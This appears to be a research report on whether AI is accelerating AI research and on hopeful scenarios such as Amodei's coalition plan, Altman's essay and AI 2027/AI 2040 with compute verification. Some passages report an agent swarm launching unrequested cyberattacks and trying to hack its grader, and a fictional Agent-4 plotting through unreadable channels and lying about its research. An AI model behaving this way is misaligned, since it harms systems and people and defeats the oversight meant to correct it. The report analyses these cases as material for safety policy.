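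Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change in the rate of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. But METR also plotted models that only Anthropic's staff had used, dated by when most employees got access, and these make a single jump much harder to defend.

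### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

AI research can also speed up because companies hire people or buy chips. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration under way in October 2026, and thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Anthropic staff disagreed about how much of the speedup to credit to AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

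The 80% is the hardest number in the study to check. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the reasons for the 80%. METR could only list the kinds of evidence it had seen, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot check that conclusion either.

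Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said that many of its conclusions matched his own. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague had reviewed this person's work. It also noted that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

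Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimates to calculate that AI alone would have raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its earlier level. AECI rose 1.9 times as fast as before, and attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI adds 0.72 to the original pace of 1. Starting from METR's rounder figure of 2 and treating the causes as factors that multiply gives nearly the same answer, because 2^0.8 is 1.74.

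The result changes a good deal if either input is wrong:

| Overall pace | AI causes 50% of the extra | AI causes 80% of the extra |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 2.8 | 1.90 | 2.44 |

There is a serious argument for the lower share. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reasons that a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments. This is separate from the compute used to train the final models. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

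software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose labour and research compute have both doubled relative to their old trends, with AI supplying the extra labour. Software progress would then be twice as fast, but the extra labour alone would have made it only 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. AI would therefore account for a little under half of the gain, and Tadepalli also puts AI's share below 50%.

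Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, and METR may have accounted for it in evidence that isn't public. If Anthropic did buy more chips, AI led to the purchase by making chips more useful. But self-sustaining acceleration means progress that speeds up without added computing power, so a pace that doubled partly because of new chips is weaker evidence for it than the same pace with a fixed number of chips.

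### Code, labour and progress

Public claims about AI's effect on research range from a 1.2-fold to a 12-fold speedup, partly because they measure different things. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

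METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that an eightfold increase in code could mean a labour uplift of 2.83. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, such as reading, planning and interpreting results, and that AI helps only with code. With that split, a standard economic model treats research labour as the square root of the code multiplied by the square root of the other work, so labour uplift is the square root of 8.

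This result roughly holds even if the two kinds of work are harder to substitute for each other, because two effects offset each other. Extra code would be worth less, so researchers would move their time to other work. They would then write eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would free many hours for the other work.

Software progress speeds up less than labour does, because experiments need chips as well as people. In Greenblatt's formula, a labour uplift of 2.83 makes software progress 2.83^0.55, or 1.77, times as fast. The overall pace of AI progress also depends on how quickly training compute grows. If algorithms and compute each account for half of normal progress, as *AI 2027* assumes, and compute keeps growing at its normal rate, the overall pace is the average of 1.77 and 1, or 1.39 times normal.

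The first row of the table follows this chain. The other rows allow for code that is longer or less useful than the code people used to write.

| Assumption about the new code | Useful code | Labour uplift | Software progress | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As good, line for line, as the old code | 8 | 2.83 | 1.77 | 1.39 |
| 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 4.4 | 2.09 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
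| 1.5 times as many lines, and half of it worth little | 2.7 | 1.63 | 1.31 | 1.15 |

The 1.83 is a rough central estimate from a small METR trial in early 2025, and the last row is based on an objection that Kwa quotes from a colleague. Kwa's own central estimate of labour uplift from coding agents is about 2.5, though he stresses that others at METR disagree. He leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding, and including it would raise all the figures.

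Cotra also works backwards from a doubling of the overall pace, which she estimates requires software progress to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. In her simple model, where labour and experiments matter equally, the required labour uplift is the square of that, so between 4 and 9. She then raises this to perhaps 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas faster. By contrast, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rates even a fourfold uplift from Anthropic's Mythos model as very unlikely.

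Cotra's figures are hard to reconcile with the code data. By the method used in the table, an AI-caused pace of 1.7 requires a labour uplift of about 5, but the uplift from coding in the spring was at most 2.8. Uplift may have grown that much by October, since Anthropic's staff had newer models by then, or AI may have started to help a lot with work other than coding. METR's 80% may also be too high. The public evidence does not show which explanation is right.

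In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to her figure of 10. METR rightly treated the polls as very loose evidence, since people can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In an earlier METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about 20%, though they were less used to AI than Anthropic's staff.

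People also report larger gains when asked about their speed than when asked about the value of their work. In a survey METR published in May (METR, 2026), respondents reported a median 3x change in speed, but only a 1.4x to 2x change in value. Someone who uses AI to produce ten extra charts in an afternoon has worked much faster, but may have added little value if only two of the charts were needed.

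### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic's estimates rose during 2026. In April, it said AI's effect was "well short of" a lasting doubling of its pace of progress. In August, it said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and that its most concrete tests were becoming less able to measure further gains (Benzinga, 2026).

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compared the August report with a private version. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Brinsa adds that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. "Not yet by a factor of 2"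 was therefore accurate but much less informative than "roughly 2" would have been. However, Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low.

The threshold is part of Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra summarises it as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. A factor of 1.7 would still fall short if AI had to cause the whole doubling.

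In September, Anthropic published a different kind of figure, the share of its research work that AI does. It reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this share as one of three measures for the public to follow. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of task types, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026). Claude then investigated how people did each type of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded each type on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

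By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that AI does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is striking even if the grading was generous, as long as it was equally generous in both months. But the figure measures how work is divided, which is only loosely related to speed. If the 26% of tasks once took 26% of people's time and now took none, with everything else unchanged, the work as a whole would go 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, since AI also helps with most of the other tasks, or smaller, since supervision takes time and Claude may lead mainly the tasks that matter least.

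Anthropic's earlier self-assessments had more basic problems. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence.

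OpenAI, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports how often its agents complete the research tasks that its staff hand to them.

These are real tasks, which makes them more relevant to research than most benchmarks. But researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, and their choices change as the agents improve. The success rate can stay flat while the agents get much better if people start giving them harder problems, and it can rise without any improvement in the agents if people learn to avoid requests that usually fail. OpenAI could check for this by giving each new model the same sample of old tasks.

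By contrast, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate.

A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be true. As ideas get harder to find, AI may be doing a growing share of the work needed to keep the pace steady, in which case the index would show no acceleration. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer models in mind. But his remark in an interview is weaker evidence than the company's own index, and Google has so far published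 nothing comparable to support it.

Google's October result is the best published evidence that AI can write most of a company's code without noticeably speeding up its progress. It doesn't refute METR's findings at Anthropic, since the two companies may use AI very differently and their indices differ.

### Longer tasks

Time horizons measure what models can do, regardless of which company uses them. In November, Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

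METR gives models and people the same tasks, so these results avoid most of the problems with self-reports. They show that the ability to do long technical tasks is growing very quickly, but not why, since horizons would also lengthen if companies simply bought more chips or collected better training data. Naam's comparison with companies' in-house figures suggests that a model can also do much worse in everyday work than on a well-defined test.

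### Tests of open-ended research

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI tested whether AI can do research without a person to guide it. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent one that people had devised and the models had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments, but neither matched the human method. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the method.

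This test comes close to what a takeoff requires, because the models had to find an improvement rather than build one that somebody had already described, but it covers only one problem. A company could also run hundreds of attempts in parallel and have its researchers discard the bad ones, so a low score for one attempt doesn't rule out useful discoveries. The test also won't stay useful for long. Once the human method is in the training data, a good score could reflect memory, and Epoch AI will need a new unpublished method to repeat the test.

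In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results. These researchers knew the questions better than any other judges could, but they also knew whose work they were judging and had their own answers to compare it with. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate.

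Both results fit most takeoff scenarios, in which AI takes over the engineering before it acquires research taste. They are also compatible with METR's estimate for Anthropic, because people who choose good experiments can run many more of them when AI does the rest. The pace could therefore double even if no AI could complete a project alone. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described early "signs of life". The failures count against forecasts that simply extend the current acceleration to full automation, because the remaining work may be the part AI is worst at.

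They may also be out of date. The models that Epoch AI tested in October were already behind the best public ones by mid-November. Kirgis and colleagues published in July, so the failure they reported is weak evidence of what models could do in December.

### Data that would settle more

Most of the open questions are about numbers the companies already have. The most useful would be monthly figures for how much compute Anthropic needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability. These would measure algorithmic progress directly, without relying on an index that is running out of hard tasks. Bot Mutiny lists algorithmic progress among the things METR saw but could not describe.

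Data on how much compute Anthropic's researchers use for experiments would test Tadepalli's objection. If that compute grew no faster than before, AI's share of the acceleration would probably be closer to METR's 80% than to Tadepalli's figure. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached any conclusion. The same two series from OpenAI and Google DeepMind would show whether Anthropic is unusual or just the only company an outsider has examined so closely.

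Even complete records would leave the cause of a speedup uncertain, because better AI, new staff and more chips all arrived together. To separate their effects, a company could give some randomly chosen research teams a model from six months earlier for a month, then compare their results with those of other teams. The company would lose some work, and a month is too short to judge the most ambitious projects. But the difference would directly measure how much the newest AI adds, which surveys, code counts and benchmark trends cannot do.

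## A good outcome through fast progress led by democracies

Faster AI research could bring new medicines sooner, as well as new dangers. In the most hopeful scenarios, powerful AI arrives soon, people put it to work quickly, and democratic countries stay far enough ahead to decide how the world uses it. The fullest account is Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei, a former biologist, runs Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in people expecting great things from AI. He acknowledged in the essay that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about benefits, and he presented his forecasts as educated guesses about a world in which everything goes right.

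### What powerful AI could speed up

The scenario begins with what Amodei calls powerful AI, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, from biology to writing. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, more skilfully than the best humans, and can work alone on a task for weeks. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. Its developer can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His definition is close to that of Top-Expert-Dominating AI. He thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026 but could also take much longer.

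He rejects both the idea that this AI would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. Just as more pilots don't help an air force that is short of planes, smarter AI does little for a laboratory that is short of something other than intelligence. Experiments take time because cells grow and patients respond at their own speed. Data can be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have too few accelerator results to choose between their many theories. Some systems are so chaotic that far more computing power lets people predict them only slightly further ahead, and the laws of physics set limits that no intelligence can get past. Laws, habits and governments can also hold back inventions that already work, as he thinks happened with nuclear power.

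Some of these limits would loosen over time. AI might, for example, develop a test on cells that replaces an animal experiment lasting months.

### A century of medicine in ten years

Amodei predicts that powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He imagines AI doing the biologist's whole job rather than just analysing data. That includes designing experiments, running them through robots or human assistants, and inventing new ways to measure things.

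Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that these discoveries account for more than half of the progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have come years earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general. Successful projects were also often small and neglected, so lack of money was not the main obstacle. Amodei concludes that with many more talented researchers, biologists could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

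He also thinks most of these discoveries are independent of one another, and the forecast depends on this. A single project can go ten times as fast only if unavoidable waiting makes up less than a tenth of the time it takes now, which is unlikely for a drug that needs years of trials. But AI could run hundreds of projects at the same time. He is therefore open to the idea of even 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one.

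He thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and researchers need many patients to detect such a small benefit. As a rule, the number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that worked five times as well would need about a twenty-fifth as many. Regulators also move faster when a treatment clearly works. They approved mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, though he thinks two would have been enough. However, even a very effective drug can have side effects that take years to appear, and a smaller trial would not reveal them sooner.

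The essay forecasts treatments for nearly all infectious diseases, cures for most mental illness, a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, and a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years. Some of this goes beyond a century of ordinary progress. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and at that rate a 95% fall would take nearly 150 years. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, but mostly because fewer children died of disease. Another doubling would require slowing ageing. Amodei acknowledges this difference and adds that researchers might not know within ten years whether they had succeeded.

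Events in 2026 fit his account of the limits but don't yet test the medical forecast. His reasoning would predict the quickest gains in mathematics, which needs no cells, patients or regulators, and an OpenAI system has solved a Millennium Prize problem. The 5 to 10 years of medical progress begin only when powerful AI exists, and current models don't meet his definition, as Patel's example of video editing shows.

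*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives a version that is easier to check, which is that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years (between 2031 and 2036). New drugs still have to go through trials, so a lack of cures in 2027 would be little evidence against this claim. A lack of very effective drugs in late trials by 2031 would be much stronger evidence.

### Poverty and work

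Amodei is less confident that AI will reduce poverty, because people and institutions constrain economic growth more than they constrain invention. Income per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and corruption could keep much of the benefit of AI from reaching the poor. He is most hopeful about health. A single-dose malaria vaccine would be far easier to distribute than repeated treatment. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years.

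He describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow 20% a year, half from better economic decisions and half from new technology. For comparison, several East Asian economies sustained about 10% in the late twentieth century. He says 20% growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person within 5 to 10 years. An income of $2,000 growing 20% a year reaches about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so even the dream scenario would need the full ten years. It would take longer if the 20% refers to total output, because the population is growing too.

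He expects AI to make workers more valuable at first. If AI does 90% of a job, people can spend all their time on the remaining 10% and get much more done. Eventually, AI may become so capable and cheap that most people can no longer earn a living this way. He suggests that a universal basic income could be a small part of the answer, and admits that nobody has described a good replacement for the current economic system. Fast growth would make such a system easier to afford, but would not determine who gets the money.

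### How the coalition would use its lead

Amodei calls his political plan an "entente strategy", the title of a paper then forthcoming from the research organisation RAND. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build more powerful AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. The coalition would then use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, an American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.

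A country might join to get cheap access to the coalition's medical AI, for instance, and each new member would further isolate the adversaries. Eventually, the adversaries would be better off giving up the competition and taking the same offer than fighting a stronger opponent. Amodei calls the best result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and many people thought liberal democracy had won for good.

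He also hopes AI would help people under autocracies. The coalition could provide them with information and AI services that their governments couldn't block or monitor. Dissidents could get advice from an AI more skilled than Srđa Popović, who helped topple the Milošević government in Serbia and has written about how to break a dictator's psychological hold on the public.

Democracies could use AI to improve their own courts and public services. Judges may interpret vague legal phrases, such as "cruel and unusual punishment", in biased or arbitrary ways. AI could apply the same standard in every case, and researchers could examine it for hidden bias in ways they cannot examine a judge. Under this proposal, AI would assist judges without replacing them. Another AI could help people get every benefit they are legally entitled to and comply with confusing rules. AI might also help citizens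 who disagree find a compromise.

Amodei describes these ideas as vague and perhaps "unrealistically utopian". His idea for courts depends on tools that can reliably find bias inside an AI system. Without them, a court could make the same unfair judgement in every case, whereas human judges make different mistakes.

### Why democracy doesn't win by default

Amodei sees "no strong reason" to think AI favours democracy in the way it favours health. A doctor who uses AI against a disease has no opponent with the same technology, but a dissident who uses AI faces a government that uses it too. He worries particularly that AI is likely to make propaganda and surveillance much more effective. He writes that the triumph of liberal democracy is not guaranteed and perhaps not even likely.

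His optimism about governance therefore depends on democracies already controlling the most powerful AI. He expects better health, education and living standards to then increase support for democracy, as they have to some extent in the past. But his essay contains a counterexample: American policymakers once expected China to become more liberal as trade made it richer, and it did not. Free information may be a better reason for hope, provided the coalition can keep it flowing into countries whose governments want to stop it.

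The whole scenario needs at least eight things to go right:

- Developers align powerful AI. The essay sets this problem aside and describes what aligned AI could do.
- Laboratories, regulators and hospitals start using AI quickly.
- Democracies build powerful AI first and prevent adversaries from buying or stealing it.
- They keep their lead long enough to turn it into a durable advantage. Amodei thinks even a temporary lead might be enough.
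- AI companies and democratic governments cooperate closely, and they share enough of the benefits to attract other countries.
- Adversaries accept the coalition's offer instead of attacking while they still can.
- The coalition's own governments remain democratic although they control the most powerful AI.
- Countries find a way to support people who can no longer earn a living.

If each of the eight had a 90% chance and none affected the others, all eight would happen only 43% of the time. But they do affect each other. For example, a government that hurries to stay ahead may leave its developers less time for alignment.

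### Altman's gentle singularity

In June 2025, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, gave a shorter and calmer account in *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that "the takeoff has started" but that living through it would probably feel manageable. People who were amazed that AI could write a beautiful paragraph soon wondered when it would write a novel, and he expects them to keep adapting this way. He also expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he thinks the world will get rich so quickly that governments can consider policies they could never afford before.

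He called the help that AI already gave AI researchers a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, and expected progress to speed up further through AI revenue and robots that build other robots. He also predicted that 2026 would probably bring AI capable of novel insights, and the year's mathematical results support that prediction.

Altman proposes solving alignment first, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available, with no person, company or country controlling too much of it. Amodei's coalition would instead begin by concentrating powerful AI among democracies and sharing it on conditions. Wide access would make it harder for one government to dominate, but it would also give powerful AI to the governments Amodei wants to hold back. Altman leaves it to society to set "broad bounds" on what users may do, and doesn't explain how countries that disagree would set them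 together.

Altman's claim about adaptation is hard to reconcile with the speed he imagines. People got used to chatbots over several years, but he also considers AI that does a decade's worth of research in a month, which would give society a month to adjust to ten years of change. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz objects that Altman tries to convince readers that everything will be fine when the default is that it will not. Altman makes alignment the first step, but his essay contains no plan in case superintelligence arrives before anyone has solved it.

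### Amodei's call to slow down

In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* kept his definition of powerful AI but concentrated on its risks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his warning that AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very hard to restrain. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the wise but very slow tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. He still saw cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies, which The Decoder described as Cold War logic. Fortune (2026) reported that in July he and more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary.

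In September, Amodei wrote that the industry had to slow down now. One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its successors. In a footnote to his 2024 essay, he had predicted that AI would help build better AI, but that the effect would be smaller than people might imagine. He was writing there about the pace of science outside AI, where experiments and institutions would still impose limits. Those limits give little protection if the danger comes from the AI systems themselves.

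His other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and that were unrelated to their task. They also tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similarly bad aims could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

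He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that employees have. Anthropic has committed to doing this on its own. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The evaluators could check whether companies kept their promises, but METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic shows that access alone doesn't let the public check the evaluators' conclusions.

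Amodei also said he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers would have had little to study. Current models can do both, and he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He still wants companies to keep training models and still expects AI to bring the benefits he described in 2024.

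In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and put "speed limits" on AI progress to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. So he still wants democracies to lead, but no longer by building as fast as they can.

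### Whether democracies can lead without racing

A race can erode safety even among companies in the same country. Joe Benton, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that many of his colleagues feel "trapped in a race to build superintelligence". He said they fear that if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place (Choe, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures*).

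Amodei believes companies can also compete to be safer, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This may work for inexpensive practices that attract staff, but the incentive is weaker when safety means releasing a profitable model a year late.

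Altman and Elon Musk quickly said they agreed with Amodei's September assessment, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Such agreement is easy until a company has to give up revenue. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. If a legal limit applied to every company, at least none would lose customers by obeying it.

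Competition between countries is harder to limit. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes Amodei's warning that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world, and summarises his argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. If American companies were nine months ahead but needed eighteen extra months for alignment, they would lose their lead halfway through unless export controls slowed China by another nine months. The original coalition plan also needs a lead to deter adversaries and persuade them to accept its offer, and the coalition will have none left for this if it uses its whole lead on safety.

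Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks what it means to lead, since one country could have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and energy. He also cites FP Analytics' warning that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if they thought American companies were close to human-level AI. A large lead meant to deter an attack might therefore provoke one. The danger would probably be greatest just before the lead became decisive, because that would be China's last chance to act.

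The Toda Peace Institute published a related objection, that rules for such dangerous systems must extend beyond one group of democracies. A coalition could make all its own AI safe and still be harmed by a badly aligned system built elsewhere.

How much this matters depends on how long alignment takes. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. If Amodei is right that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk, a modest lead combined with export controls might provide enough time. If Lifland is right, democracies would probably need an agreement with China.

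## A good outcome through a negotiated delay

If making AI safe takes many years, no country's lead alone will provide enough time. The AI Futures Project has published two stories in which AI development slows down and the world survives. In *AI 2027*, one American company holds back for a few months. In *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A* and published in July 2026, the United States and China together delay superintelligence for ten years.

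### A pause of a few months

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* begins in October 2027, when the committee must decide what to do about Agent-4. As a compromise, it locks the shared memory through which the copies of Agent-4 exchange thoughts that people can't read. The copies then have to write to each other in English, which makes it harder for them to plot. OpenBrain also brings in dozens of outside alignment researchers. They catch Agent-4 lying about its research, and the company shuts it down and goes back to an older, weaker model.

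OpenBrain then trains a new series of AIs that reason in English. When one of them misbehaves, researchers can read its reasoning and change the training. The new AIs are less capable at first, so the president makes the other leading American companies sell OpenBrain most of their chips to keep it ahead of China. In 2028, the series produces a superintelligence with the aims its developers intended, and the American government negotiates a peace with China.

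The authors wrote that they were aiming for accurate prediction and that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation." They finished the race ending first, then wrote a more hopeful one from roughly the same premises. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, compares the hopeful ending to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate last throw in American football, because it shows that things could turn out well but doesn't offer a strategy. In that ending, researchers have to solve alignment within months, and a handful of people end up in command of the most powerful AI in the world.

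### What sets Plan A in motion

Plan A is a recommendation. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some text to its successor, explains the premise in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. In the story, the American government makes only good decisions, while every other country follows its own interests, even when that means trying to thwart America.

In the story, AI still needs human managers to write software in 2028, but AI companies are growing fast and people have begun to notice the effects on jobs. There have also been several scares like the one Anthropic's Mythos model caused in 2026. AI becomes the main issue of the 2028 presidential election. Kokotajlo describes the new president's options in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours.

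| Plan | What the United States does | What the authors expect |
|---|---|---|
| D | Lets its companies race | An intelligence explosion at full speed, with AIs in charge of research and weapons |
| C | Spends its lead over China on safety rules | A delay of a few months at most |
| B | Does the same, and sabotages Chinese AI | More time, but a conflict with China |
| S | Agrees with other countries to stop creating new AIs | A deal that could plausibly collapse within about a decade |
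| A | Agrees with China on slower, open and inspected development | Superintelligence in 2040 |

Plans B, C and D also have short stories, in which talks with China fail because the United States refuses to let China check American compliance. Under Plan A, the president accepts Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

### The terms of the deal

The two governments ban intelligence explosions driven by automated research, so AI improves at roughly the pace of recent decades. Companies have to publish their research. Several companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability, so none of them gains a monopoly. If the deal collapses, each side loses the chips it has added since signing.

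In *Executive summary*, the blogger hardlyworking1 describes a scenario in which each country declares its computing infrastructure and the whole world stops training new models, while existing ones continue to serve customers. After long negotiations, training resumes under new rules. Each country regulates its own companies, without a world regulator, and can see what the others are doing. The United States and China raise the permitted level of capability together. Other countries follow the same rules in exchange for access to the AIs and a share of the wealth.

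Alexander thinks China could plausibly agree because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. By the same logic, a deal would be harder to reach if the United States lost its lead. Some readers quoted by Mowshowitz doubt that the two sides could agree even now, because China would accept equality but not a treaty that locked in American superiority, while Americans would insist on staying ahead. Plan A lets China catch up, so the United States may be harder to persuade than China.

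### Checking the limits on computing

Training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) reports that one company, TSMC in Taiwan, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced ones. Inspectors can therefore start at the factories, by counting the chips and making sure only licensed customers receive them.

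Inspectors find existing chips by looking for data centres that use as much electricity as a small city and tracing the rest through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that they would find 98.5% of the chips. The owners then move these chips to licensed sites that the other country can inspect.

Inspectors also need to know what the chips are being used for, because the same chip can run a model for customers or train a new one. Some monitoring could be built into the chips, and some could be done by separate devices attached to them. During the initial ban on training, for example, inspectors could record a random sample of a data centre's work and repeat it on chips they trust. If the results matched those of an approved model, and the approved work used nearly all of the site's capacity, little would be left for secret training.

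None of this equipment is ready for use in a treaty, and Alexander says it would take one to two years to prepare. According to 80,000 Hours, the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes research already under way and recommends that a team of independent attackers test the equipment and publish its failures. Data centres are among the easier things to inspect. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* warns of severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons.

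The remaining 1.5% of chips could be in a secret laboratory. By the scenario's calculation, such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, but a rough calculation shows that this depends heavily on the assumptions. In the scenario, AI by default takes two months to get from top-expert level to superintelligence. If research speed were proportional to the number of chips, a project with 1.5% as many chips would take 11 years. But smaller projects duplicate less work. With λ at 0.8, as in the earlier worked example, 1.5% of the chips would give 3.5% of the speed, and the same step would take less than five years. The project would also have to reach top-expert level first, unless it stole a model that already had.

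### Open research and closed models

Companies publish what they do in their training data centres, including their network designs, training methods and alignment techniques. Customers' conversations remain private. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders can check their work.

This openness lets safety researchers everywhere study the leading systems and lets the public see what values a company is training into its AI. It also lets rivals catch up, and it gives companies less reason to hunt for a powerful new algorithm, since they can't keep it to themselves.

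The weights stay secret because a covert project could use a stolen expert-level model to do its research. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the model's safeguards, and the main worry is that terrorists would use such a model to design biological weapons.

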